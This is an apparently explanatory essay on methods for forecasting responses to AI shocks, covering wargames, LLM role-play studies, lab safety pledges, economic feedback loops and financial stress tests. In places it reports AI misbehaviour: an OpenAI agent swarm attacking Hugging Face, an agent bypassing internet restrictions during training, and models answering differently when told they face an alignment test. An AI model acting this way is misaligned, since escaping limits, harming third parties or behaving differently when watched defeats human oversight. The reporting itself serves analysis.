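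The game's facilitators chair the discussion and also judge what the players' actions achieve. If a facilitator believes that racing leads to accidents, games in which players race will tend to have accidents. A repeated pattern of accidents may therefore reflect the facilitators' beliefs as much as the effects of racing. Running more games with the same facilitators would not remove this bias, but running the same game with different facilitators might expose it.

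A few runs can show that a response is possible. If a group of former officials recommends cooperating with China against a rogue AI, an author can't dismiss that response as unthinkable. Estimating how often governments would choose it is much harder. Players in a session influence one another, so Robot Insurgency provides four observations rather than fifty. Even if all four groups had made the same choice, a conventional 95 per cent lower bound on how often similar groups would do so would be 47 per cent, since 0.47 to the fourth power is about 0.05. A different response that one group in five would choose has a 41 per cent chance of not appearing in any of four sessions.

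More runs would improve these odds. Girven, a member of the RAND team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 27 player hours per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. Girven says the aim is preparedness, not prediction, which fits what the exercises can deliver.

To measure a response, an organiser could vary one fact at random. For example, half of the groups might learn immediately who launched the attack, while the others remained uncertain. The difference between their recommendations would show how much attribution matters, at least to people of this kind. Smith and colleagues plan something similar, in which future players may be able to trace the attack quickly, but they do not mention assigning that ability at random.

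### How language models play

The newest comparisons suggest that a language model playing a cabinet minister often produces different decisions from those of former officials. Models are an attractive substitute for officials because they can run the same role a thousand times.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American graduate students in four crisis simulations. The models received the same briefings and options as the students, who played countries, companies and agencies, and chose economic, security and political actions from lists of three to six. The models matched the students' choices 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second.

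A player choosing at random from three to six options would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, which makes the second-round figures look especially poor. Some of the decline between rounds may come from leaving out the easiest case, a wildfire simulation that had the highest agreement but only one round. The models' explanations were mostly about stability and cooperation, even though their choices became more severe in the second round. An author who read only the explanations might think the simulated governments were more peaceful than their decisions showed.

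Small changes in a prompt can also change a model's response rule. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied five features of the war, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and asked each model about all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the questions with an added sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

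Willingness fell for every model, and the average dropped from 20.7 to 7.3. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The sentence also changed which factor most often had the largest effect, from the chance of success (17 of the 20 models) to civilian victims (12 of the 20), so an author can't correct for the wording just by adding 13 points. Chupilkin's study had no human players, so it doesn't show which version is closer to a real leader, but it is a good reason not to tell a simulated government that it is taking part in a safety study.

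Models also don't differ from people in a consistent direction. Teo reviewed 15 studies of strategic games and found that models were mostly fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the theoretical solution. In one study of the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 per cent of the time and people 37 per cent. Other researchers have found more aggression in crises. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts a wargame with eight model-played nations in which every model tended to escalate. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites a study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Most of these comparisons used models that are now old, and Teo relied largely on abstracts.

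More capable models may not be better stand-ins for human decision-makers. Teo cites a study of the ultimatum game in which models with stronger reasoning played closer to the theoretical solution and less like real people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) identifies a related theme in the literature, that models become more deterministic as they become more capable. Repeated runs of such a model could give nearly the same answer each time and so understate how much real people would disagree.

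Teo's explanation starts from

human choice = theoretical choice + δ,

where δ is the gap that arises because people can't work out the full solution and fall back on rules of thumb. He argues that in well-known games models leave out δ, because they can retrieve the solution from the textbooks in their training data. This would explain the ultimatum result, but it fits less well with a tournament that Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, organised in late 2025. Each entrant spread 100 campaign trips across nine states and won every state to which it sent more trips than its opponent. This is a version of Colonel Blotto, a game that theorists have studied for a century. More than 200 people entered, and they did better than the models, whose entries were simpler and more stereotyped.

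People in that tournament hardly changed their strategies when models joined, but in an experiment that Teo cites, where players tried to guess a number below the group's average, people chose differently against models. An author therefore has little basis for assuming that rivals will treat an AI opponent as they treat a human one.

In some scenarios, the actor is an AI agent. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models tend to cooperate when they play competing firms that decide how much to produce. Using them to represent human managers would therefore probably understate competition. But the paper also notes that companies are beginning to let such agents manage generators and batteries in electricity markets. A language model is the natural choice for representing those agents, provided that the scenario's author uses the model and instructions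 that the companies would use.

The most defensible use of language models here is to probe mechanisms and generate hypotheses, as *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) recommends. An author might run a briefing through several models with several wordings to find options she had missed, then present the best ones to people.

### If-then commitments

AI developers have published some response rules of their own, known as if-then commitments. These are promises about what a developer will do, unlike if-then scenarios, which are claims about consequences. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes a general form in which the developer names a capability and the safeguards it will require once a model has it, and promises to delay deployment if necessary. The paper presents such commitments as a way to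 prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily.

According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies that signed the commitments at the 2024 summit promised that in extreme cases they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds set in advance.

Before treating such a promise as a fixed rule, the author has to find out who tests for the capability, who decides whether the safeguards are adequate, and whether the company can change the promise. A developer that tests only before release might keep its promise about deployment and still run a dangerous model internally for months.

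In the Alder and Birch game, a promise to wait affects a rival only if the rival believes it and would rather wait than deploy alone. With the original payoffs, Birch would treat Alder's promise as an opportunity to deploy alone.

### What the laboratories did in 2026

It is often assumed that competition in AI races makes developers abandon their promises, and Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 supports this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic's decision to pause therefore depends on its rivals, much as Alder's choice does, as well as on its own model and safeguards. Scenarios that treated the old pledge as fixed are now out of date.

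OpenAI's conduct contradicts the stronger assumption that no leading developer will stop while its rivals continue. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

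A second pause followed in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI said it would stop all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. Google announced a new frontier model within days, so OpenAI had not waited for its competitors to stop.

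Incidents prompted both of these pauses. OpenAI responded differently when its GPT-6 Astra model crossed a capability threshold the company had defined in advance. On 1 September, it classed Astra as its first model with "Critical" cyber capabilities, and two days later it began a limited release, with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced hacking requests. A scenario in which the developer pauses at the threshold would have been wrong. It would have been more accurate to assume that the developer adds safeguards at the threshold and pauses after a visible failure.

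The second rule was written with hindsight and is based on one company's behaviour over a few months. OpenAI also had reasons to pause besides caution, since it needed to contain its own agents and could expect legal and political trouble after another attack. In the game, the incidents probably lowered its payoff from continuing. They don't show what OpenAI would have done if the danger had appeared only in a test result, or if it had been a year behind its competitors.

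A cautious author could therefore run a scenario at least twice, once with developers that pause only after a public incident and once with developers that also pause on internal evidence. If both runs end the same way, the disagreement about racing doesn't matter for that scenario.

Developers may also match each other's restraint. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and committed his company to accepting outside evaluators. *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026), in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed and pledged to do the same. This resembles Birch following Alder's public move, but it is weak evidence that either company would match a pause, because hosting evaluators costs far less than going six months without a new product.

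## Following responses that feed back on the shock

Some responses change the conditions that caused them. In the invented economy, 3 per cent of paid work disappears even after employers have found other uses for half of the freed labour. The people who did that work have less to spend. Firms then sell less and cut more work, which reduces spending again.

### Adding up the rounds

The loop gain is the further change that one unit of change causes after one trip round a feedback loop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people cut their spending by 50 cents for every $1 of pay they lose and cover the rest from savings and benefits. If firms spend 60 per cent of their revenue on labour and shrink in proportion, they cut pay by another 30 cents, so the loop gain is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If firms also try to protect their profits by giving agents work that people were paid a further 30 cents to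 do, the loop gain is 0.6.

Call the first-round effect d, the loop gain g and the total effect u. Every point of lost work causes g further points, so

u = d + g × u, which rearranges to u = d / (1 − g).

With d = 3 points, the total is 4.3 points if g is 0.3 and 7.5 points if g is 0.6. Adding up the rounds (d + gd + g²d and so on) gives the same answer, as long as g is below 1.

If g is exactly 1, every round is as large as the one before and the total has no limit. If g is above 1, the rounds keep growing and the formula gives a meaningless negative number. An author who estimates a loop gain of 1 or more therefore has to say what stops the loop. In the invented economy, agents can do only 20 per cent of paid work, so firms would eventually run out of tasks to hand over.

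A government can weaken the loop. If it restores a fraction p of whatever work is missing, for example by subsidising jobs, the total becomes

u = d / (1 − g + p).

With g at 0.6 and p at 0.4, the total is 3.75 points, half of what it would have been without the government's response. The government restores only 1.5 points (0.4 × 3.75). The rest of the improvement comes from losses that never happen, because people who keep their income keep spending.

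The table shows the percentage points of paid work lost after successive trips round the loop, starting from 3.

| | One trip | Two trips | Four trips | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0.3 | 3.90 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| g = 0.6 | 4.80 | 5.88 | 6.92 | 7.50 |
| g = 0.6, p = 0.4 | 3.60 | 3.72 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| g = 1.1 | 6.30 | 9.93 | 18.32 | No limit |

An author also has to say how long a trip takes. If a trip takes six months, the four-trip column shows the economy after two years. If the government acts only then, the loss reaches 6.9 points before falling back towards 3.75, and families who have already lost their homes don't automatically get them back.

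Early data may not show whether a loop will settle. After one trip, a loop that will settle at 7.5 points and one that will never settle are only 1.5 points apart. Errors in g also matter more as g approaches 1. Raising g from 0.3 to 0.4 adds 0.7 points to the eventual total, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 15.

### A scenario with no brake

CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (February 2026), better known as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, describes a loop of this kind in the American economy. The investment research firm wrote it as a memo from June 2028 and said it was a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, AI does everything investors hoped, and this causes a slump. Unemployment reaches 10.2 per cent, share prices fall 38 per cent from their October 2026 peak, and labour's share of GDP drops from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent.

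The slump starts when firms lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. Those workers then spend less. Firms that lose sales automate more to protect their profits, which leads to more layoffs. Software companies default on their loans, homeowners start to fall behind on their mortgages, and the government can't agree on a rescue. CitriniResearch calls this a "negative feedback loop with no natural brake", although engineers would call it positive feedback because it amplifies the original change. In the terms used above, the claim is that g is at least 1 and p is close to zero.

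The loop gain is roughly the product of the strengths of its links, so weakening any one link weakens the whole loop. The memo had unsettled investors, and within days Citadel Securities, a large market-making firm, published a rebuttal by Frank Flight. Lichtenberg (2026) summarised the rebuttal for Fortune in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*.

### Layoffs and lower spending

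In the memo, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen, so a recession gives it no reason to cut back on AI. Software firms that charge per user lose revenue when their customers lay people off, and they respond by replacing their own staff with AI.

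Flight pointed out that job advertisements for software engineers were 11 per cent higher in early 2026 than a year before, and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. This counts against the memo's claim that mass layoffs were already beginning, but we can infer little from it about how layoffs would affect the economy if they came later. He also expects adoption to follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then levelling off.

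His more important objection is that AI may complement office workers, as Microsoft Office did. CitriniResearch anticipated this argument and replied that earlier technologies created jobs only people could do, whereas AI keeps improving at the jobs displaced workers would move to. They disagree about how much displaced work employers reabsorb, which determines the first-round effect, d. If employers in the invented economy reabsorbed 80 per cent of it instead of 50, d would be 1.2 points, and even a loop gain of 0.6 would bring the total to only 3 points.

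The memo's link from layoffs to spending depends on well-paid people doing much of the spending. CitriniResearch attributes about 65 per cent of American consumer spending to the top fifth of earners. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026), which puts a very similar loop into equations, gives a range of 47 to 65 per cent, so CitriniResearch's figure is at the upper end.

The memo also assumes that a 2 per cent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 to 4 per cent. By the memo's figures, white-collar workers account for about 75 per cent of that spending. If 2 per cent of them lost their jobs and stopped such spending altogether, total discretionary spending would fall by about 1.5 per cent. The remaining 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points would have to come from people who still have jobs but spend less for fear of losing them, or from layoffs that mostly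 hit the biggest spenders. Both are possible, but their combined effect would have to be at least as large as the direct one.

Flight replies that higher productivity lowers costs and prices, so people can buy more, and that companies reinvest their profits, pay them out or pay tax on them. Suppose that in the invented economy, the owners and AI suppliers who receive each displaced dollar of pay spend 20 cents of it domestically. The net fall in spending is then 30 cents instead of 50. With g at 0.3, the first round of feedback shrinks from 0.9 to 0.54 points. This correction applies only to pay lost to agents. When a firm cuts pay because its sales have fallen, nobody else receives the money.

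Some details in the memo support Flight. In it, shopping agents find people cheaper insurance and deliveries, and cut the buyer's side of estate agents' commission from 2.5–3 per cent to under 1 per cent. CitriniResearch treats these changes mainly as losses to the companies, but they also save customers money.

Lichtenberg reports a reply to Flight based on the "Engels' pause", a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per head rose but wages stagnated. Robert Allen, the economist who named it, thinks Britain and America have been in another since the early 1970s. These cases show that workers can miss out on productivity gains for decades, but they are poor evidence of a collapse in demand, since output kept growing in the first pause and American consumer spending has kept rising since the 1970s. Chen's better reply is that falling prices don't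 reduce a fixed mortgage payment.

Displaced workers in the memo also take jobs such as driving for Uber, which pushes down wages in those jobs. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, by contrast, wages outside office work rise by a third, but that model leaves out falling demand and makes it hard for office workers to change fields. A first step in choosing between the two predictions would be to find out how easily office workers move into jobs such as driving.

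### More automation, bad loans and a slow government

Flight argues that rapid automation would drive up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks, which would reduce the loop gain as automation spread. But this might take a long time if the memo's prices are right. Its AI agent costs $200 a month and does the work of a product manager paid $180,000 a year, so the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the manager was cheaper. Falling salaries would also narrow the gap.

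If agents save a firm money, it has a reason to adopt them in good times as well as bad. Lost sales therefore lead to more automation only if managers had been putting off changes that would already have saved money, perhaps because reorganising is unpleasant. CitriniResearch describes one such case, in which boards demand action after their companies' share prices halve. But a firm that is short of customers also has less money for reorganisation and less work to automate.

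The credit losses begin with loans to software companies. Investors in private credit (loans made by funds instead of banks) usually can't withdraw their money for years, so losses need not cause a run. According to the memo, the losses can still spread because asset managers have bought life insurers and invested policyholders' savings in such loans. When the loans go bad, regulators require the insurers to hold more capital, so the insurers have to raise it or sell assets in a falling market. This step is specific enough for an insurance regulator to check, and Lichtenberg's summary of the rebuttal doesn't address it.

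A milder version of the credit problem has already appeared. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor, told Parliament in a letter, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, that fears of AI disruption had contributed to a fall in software shares and to concern about private credit. Both came from what investors expected AI to do to software companies and did not require mass layoffs.

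For mortgages, Chen considers a borrower whose income is 1.5 times her debt payments and who has a 2.1 per cent chance of defaulting within a year. A permanent 20 per cent fall in her income raises that chance to 18 per cent, and a 30 per cent fall raises it to 40 per cent. A crisis would also require many borrowers to lose income at the same time and lenders to be unable or unwilling to change the loan terms. House prices fell 40 per cent in Detroit in the 2000s and 30 per cent in Houston in the 1980s, but Chen notes that such local collapses need not become national.

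The last link, the missing government response, seems the weakest. By June 2028, the memo's recession has lasted more than a year and a presidential election is approaching, yet Congress is still arguing about payments to displaced workers. CitriniResearch acknowledges that the government accepted deficits of 15 per cent during Covid-19, but argues that everyone expected that emergency to end. Even if politicians were more cautious in a crisis with no expected end, a small response would help. In the invented economy, with g at 0.6, a p of 0.1 lowers the total from 7.5 to 6 points.

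### The loop as a set of equations

Chen, an engineer at New York University, published the formal version in March 2026 and describes it as a stress test, not a forecast. In it, labour's share of income falls as AI replaces people directly and as firms automate more when sales disappoint, while new tasks for people push the share back up. Adoption follows an S-curve, so Flight's point about the shape of adoption doesn't by itself rule out a slump.

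There are three possible paths. If new tasks appear faster than AI replaces old ones, labour's share holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly but AI's abilities grow at less than a threshold rate, the share settles at a lower level. Above the threshold, it heads for zero unless the government intervenes. Leaving out new tasks, which raise it, the threshold is

f × (1 − βc) / βc

where c is the proportion of labour income that people spend, β is the strength of firms' reaction to weak sales, and f is how readily firms replace people directly. The nearest counterpart to the loop gain is βc. As it approaches 1, the threshold falls to zero, so that any improvement in AI would be explosive.

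Chen sets c at 0.85 and β at 0.30, and runs the model with AI's abilities growing by 5, 20 and 40 per cent a year. At 5 per cent, labour's share declines slowly. At 20 per cent, consumption falls by 5 to 12 per cent over ten years, compared with 5 per cent in the recession of 2007 to 2009. At 40 per cent, consumption falls by 15 to 30 per cent.

In 2,000 runs with randomly drawn parameters, the median result was benign, but about 14 per cent ended with demand more than 30 per cent too low. Chen compares this with the probability of a major financial crisis in a given decade. But the 14 per cent depends on the ranges chosen for the parameters, so it does not measure how likely such a shortfall is.

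How quickly the government responds matters a great deal. With AI's abilities growing at 20 per cent a year, large transfers that start after six months keep labour's share above 40 per cent. Transfers less than a third that size, starting after more than two years, don't prevent a very deep fall. Chen estimates that new transfer programmes take one to three years to set up and retraining takes three to ten, while unemployment insurance responds almost at once. An author who includes a policy offset should therefore give it a starting date.

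The mathematics has serious problems. With Chen's values, including 0.15 for f, the threshold is

0.15 × 0.745 / 0.255 = 0.44,

or growth of 44 per cent a year, and new tasks would raise it further. The 40 per cent run is supposed to illustrate the explosive path, yet it falls below the threshold. The formula also implies that the more readily firms replace people, the faster AI has to improve before the loop explodes, which is the wrong way round. And in the proof, a stronger reaction to weak sales makes labour's share return to its resting point faster, when the argument requires it to do the opposite.

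Some of the results follow directly from the settings. Chen set the rate of new tasks to roughly balance displacement when AI's abilities grow by 5 per cent a year and to fall behind at 20 per cent, so the finding that rapid progress overwhelms new tasks is an assumption. The equations also require the shares of labour and capital income that people spend to add up to 1, so owners of capital spend only 15 per cent of their income, compared with published estimates of 30 to 40 per cent. Chen acknowledges that this strengthens the feedback and defends it as suitable for a stress test.

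The paper's wage data don't support the model. Across 22 groups of occupations, wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in those more exposed to AI. The same was true between 2015 and 2019, before generative AI was in use, and the change between the two periods is not statistically significant (p = 0.14). The paper's most useful contribution may be its list of eleven predictions, each with a result that would count against it. One prediction is that wages will stagnate or unemployment will rise in occupations exposed to AI, and it would be wrong if workers in those occupations do better than others through 2028.

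### Why firms can pass alone and fail together

Feedback between financial firms is easy to miss because regulators usually test each firm separately. As an example with invented numbers, suppose ten identical funds have borrowed money to buy the bonds of AI companies, and bad news lowers the price of the bonds by 5 per cent. For every 1 per cent the price falls, each fund has to sell enough bonds to push the price down by another 0.06 per cent.

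If a regulator tests one fund and assumes the others do nothing, the loop gain is 0.06 and the price falls by 5 / 0.94, or 5.3 per cent. If all ten sell, the loop gain is 0.6 and the price falls by 5 / 0.4, or 12.5 per cent. If each fund fails when the price falls by 10 per cent, every fund would pass the regulator's test even though all ten would fail if they all sold.

In a system-wide exercise, the organiser can ask all the firms what they would do, work out how their combined actions would affect prices, and then ask them to respond to the new prices. The organiser can also discover that several firms plan to sell to the same buyer. A regulator could get the right answer from separate tests by telling each fund to assume a fall of 12.5 per cent, but only if it already knew that number. The Federal Reserve's stress test has this limitation, because it calculates the banks' losses from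 an assumed 58 per cent fall in share prices without working out how the banks' reactions would affect those prices.

The result depends on how alike the funds are. If four of the ten funds bought bonds when the price fell, in the same amounts that the others sold, the loop gain would be 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 and the price would fall by only 5.7 per cent. Regulators worry about AI trading agents because funds that delegate decisions to similar agents may lose the differences that would have steadied the market.

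### The Bank of England's scenarios

In early 2026, a parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach to AI and called for AI-specific stress tests. Breeden replied in April that the Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI investment, development and adoption, and would use them so that its wider stress tests, including system-wide exercises, covered a broad range of outcomes. The Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on simulations of AI trading agents, to find out when they would herd, or all buy or sell together. Breeden gave no results, but said this work might extend to testing whether agents with different objectives would do less harm.

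At that time, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee did not think financial firms were using advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but it warned that the risk could increase quickly. It asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee returned to the subject in November and considered how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, making markets more volatile and cash harder to raise.

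AI also features in the Bank's current system-wide exercise, its second, which concerns private markets. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal, describes the exercise's scenario as a global supply and geopolitical shock that causes a deep recession. In this scenario, AI companies lose value and AI development slows.

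This is almost the reverse of the CitriniResearch scenario, where the damage comes from AI working too well. Preparing for one doesn't necessarily help with the other. A lender that has cut its loans to data centres is safer if AI disappoints, but it could still lose money on software companies and their former employees' mortgages if AI succeeds.

The exercise is due to finish in 2027. Claims Journal cites an unnamed source who says that turmoil caused by AI is one option for the next exercise, and others who say that the Bank has made no decision and has alternatives. If the Bank chooses AI, it will have to decide whether to test for failure, success or herding agents, since each would start a different feedback loop.

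In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in late November, the Bank of England warned about cyber risks from the newest AI models and about borrowing by the AI industry. The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* reports that the largest builders of data centres were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank described the financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque" and thought this made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

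Share prices had fallen by about 4 to 6 per cent in three months because of doubts about AI, with little effect on other markets so far. This is only mildly reassuring, because forced selling often begins when losses reach a limit, such as the funds' 10 per cent limit in the invented example. A loop gain measured during a small fall may therefore be much too low for a large one.

### The European Central Bank's analysis

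The European Central Bank (ECB) described a similar loop in November. According to *ECB varnar*, published by the Swedish outlet Realtid, ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić warned that if investors suddenly lowered their valuations of AI companies, people might withdraw money from investment funds, which would then have to sell assets and add to the stress. He also thought that problems with AI, government debt and non-bank lenders could occur at the same time. Estimating each loop separately would then understate the total, for the same reason that testing each fund separately does.

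As AI companies rely more on debt, a shock to their share prices can spread to bond prices. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB considers euro-area banks well placed to absorb a shock but finds weaker safeguards among some investment funds and other non-banks. But banks get a significant share of their funding from non-banks, according to TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*.

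The technology itself can also connect firms. Weistroffer's ECB paper *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) examined how banks and asset managers use AI. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the finding that firms relying on the same few providers can share risks even if they use AI for different tasks. A fault in one model could affect a bank's credit scoring and a fund's trading on the same day. A regulator who looked only at what each firm used AI for would not expect their losses to coincide.

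Banks' direct exposure is modest. UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* reports that euro-area banks had promised €24.3 billion in financing to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain by June 2026. The companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it. Firms that can no longer sell bonds tend to draw on their credit lines, so banks could see their lending to these companies rise by more than 80% just as the companies ran into trouble.

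## Responses that change because actors see the change coming

In the invented economy, firms cut jobs after their sales fall, and the government steps in after work has disappeared, so neither acts on what it expects. Suppose the government now announces that, from next year, firms must pay a one-time levy on each task they newly hand over to agents. Tasks handed over before then are exempt, so firms hurry to hand them over, and adoption this year rises from 30 to 45 per cent of the tasks that agents can do.

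Agents then take over 9 per cent of paid work (0.20 × 0.45) instead of 6. Employers still find other uses for half of it, so the first-round effect is 4.5 points instead of 3. With a loop gain of 0.6 and a policy offset of 0.4, the total is

4.5 / (1 − 0.6 + 0.4) = 5.6 points,

compared with 3.75 without the announcement. The government wanted to slow automation and has sped it up for a year.

Whether an expected levy speeds up or slows down adoption depends on its design, so a scenario needs to specify more than that firms expect one. If firms had to pay every year on all the work their agents do, handing tasks over early would save them nothing, and some would hold back. The rush may also be temporary. If firms would have handed over the same tasks next year anyway, the extra 1.9 points of lost work arrive a year early but don't add to the eventual total.

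### Lucas's critique

The American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that rules of behaviour estimated under one policy may not hold under another. He wrote the usual approach to economic policy roughly as

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, chance)

where θ stands for the parameters that describe behaviour, such as how much of an extra dollar people spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, put a new policy into the equation and left θ alone. But people choose how to behave partly by looking ahead, and a new policy gives them something different to expect. So θ itself depends on the policy. In the invented economy, the adoption rate, the loop gain and the policy offset all belong to θ.

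Lucas accepted that the economic models of his day made good short-term forecasts, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them. But he denied that this accuracy was evidence the models could be used to compare policies. A model that has predicted AI adoption well for a year may still be useless for predicting adoption under a levy.

One of Lucas's examples closely resembles the levy. Governments sometimes offer firms a tax credit for buying equipment, and economists had estimated its effect by treating every change in the credit as permanent. Lucas assumed capital costs firms 14 per cent a year and equipment loses 15 per cent of its value a year. Suppose a machine costs $100 and the credit is worth 10 per cent.

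| | Cost of owning the machine for a year | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | $14 of interest + $15 of wear = $29.00 | |
| Permanent credit | 10 per cent less = $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Credit for this year only | $90 + $12.60 of interest − $85 of remaining value = $17.60 | $11.40 |

With the one-year credit, the firm buys at a discount and ends the year with a machine worth $85, because new machines sell at full price again. It saves nearly four times as much as it would under a permanent credit, and in Lucas's model investment rises in proportion.

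The gap widens if firms know that credits come and go, because they then have a reason to wait in years without one. For a credit that lasts a year on average and returns after about five, Lucas calculated a response 4.5 times what economists would have predicted. For a credit that is almost always brief and quick to return, the response was about 7 times the prediction. Both figures come from a simple model in which firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas thought slower adjustment would probably lower the 4.5 somewhat.

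Lucas was optimistic about predicting responses to stable rules that everyone understands. But the American investment tax credit of 1962 was new, so economists would have had to work out what rule firms thought the government was following, and he doubted that they could. A first levy on AI agents would pose the same problem. Firms would have to guess whether the next government would repeal or double it, and the scenario's author would have to predict those guesses.

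### Fixing a path or choosing a shock

Macroeconomists often need a forecast that assumes a particular future path, such as interest rates staying at 4 per cent for two years. Waggoner and Zha published an influential method for this in 1999. The forecaster estimates a vector autoregression, a set of equations that predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables, and then fixes the future path of one variable. The method uses past data to infer which shocks would probably have produced that path and how they would affect the other variables.

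*Structural Scenario Analysis and Stress Testing with Vector Autoregressions* (Antolín-Díaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramírez, 2017) points out that forecasts of this kind usually leave open what caused the path. It develops the "structural scenario", in which the scenario's writer also chooses the shock that drives the path.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that two-thirds of past surprises in AI adoption came from agents getting cheaper and one-third from labour shortages. When adoption rises by 10 points because agents are cheaper, employment falls by 2 per cent. When it rises by 10 points because staff are hard to find, employment rises by 1 per cent. A forecast that fixes only the path of adoption blends the two:

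(2/3 × −2) + (1/3 × 1) = −1 per cent.

That answer is right for someone who learns that adoption has risen but doesn't know why. An author whose scenario is about cheaper agents should use −2. For the same reason, learning that a law has passed is different from passing one.

A rush to adopt AI before a levy takes effect would be a third cause of adoption, and past data on the other two don't show its effects. The published version, *Structural scenario analysis with SVARs* (Antolin-Diaz, Petrella and Rubio-Ramirez, 2021), adds a measure for comparing how plausible scenarios are, but judging whether a shock to AI adoption is unusual requires a record of ordinary shocks.

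The record is very short. Only about 16 quarters passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and October 2026, while each equation in a vector autoregression with four variables and four quarters of past values has 17 coefficients to estimate, including the constant. The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey offers more observations, but the Bureau has changed the survey question twice in a year. Structural scenarios need further evidence to tell the shocks apart, such as dates on which the price of agents fell for reasons unrelated to the labour market.

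### When a counterfactual survives the critique

McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?*, found conditions under which economists can evaluate a new policy rule without being subject to Lucas's critique. Economists need to have measured the effects of both surprise changes to current policy and surprise news about policy in later years.

The method could be applied to the levy if past announcements had unexpectedly changed it for the current year, the next year and the year after that, and economists had measured how adoption responded each time. They could then find a mix of announcements, all made today, that would lead firms to expect exactly the levies a new rule would bring. If firms care only about the levies they expect to pay, they will respond to this mix as they would to the rule.

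*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) attributes the method's robustness to the announcements all arriving on one date, so that people revise their plans once, for the whole period. If the government instead surprised firms every January, firms would presumably come to expect surprises, and their past responses would be a poor guide to their future ones.

AI deployment fits these conditions badly. Central banks have announced interest-rate decisions for decades, but there is no comparable series of surprise levies on AI agents. The method also assumes that responses are proportional, so that twice the news produces twice the reaction. Adoption can't stay proportional for long, because it starts slowly and can't exceed 100 per cent.

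The hardest assumption to defend is that people respond only to the expected path of policy. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) combines this assumption with a related result and describes the combination as a "scope condition", not a resolution of the critique. The assumption could fail if firms took a levy as a sign that officials had seen alarming evidence about AI, or that stricter rules would follow.

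An author can still borrow an estimate of the response from an area with a longer record, such as tax credits for equipment. The estimate then belongs in the baseline as a judged entry, with the reasons for thinking that firms treat agents like machines. They might not, because a firm that rents agents by the month owns none it could sell when the levy begins.

### What expected AI should do to interest rates

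Bond prices are one way to check whether anyone is already acting on expectations about AI. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would already be high. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, and no reason to save for later if they expect AI to kill everyone. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract lenders.

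In the simplest of the models they draw on,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + annual risk of extinction

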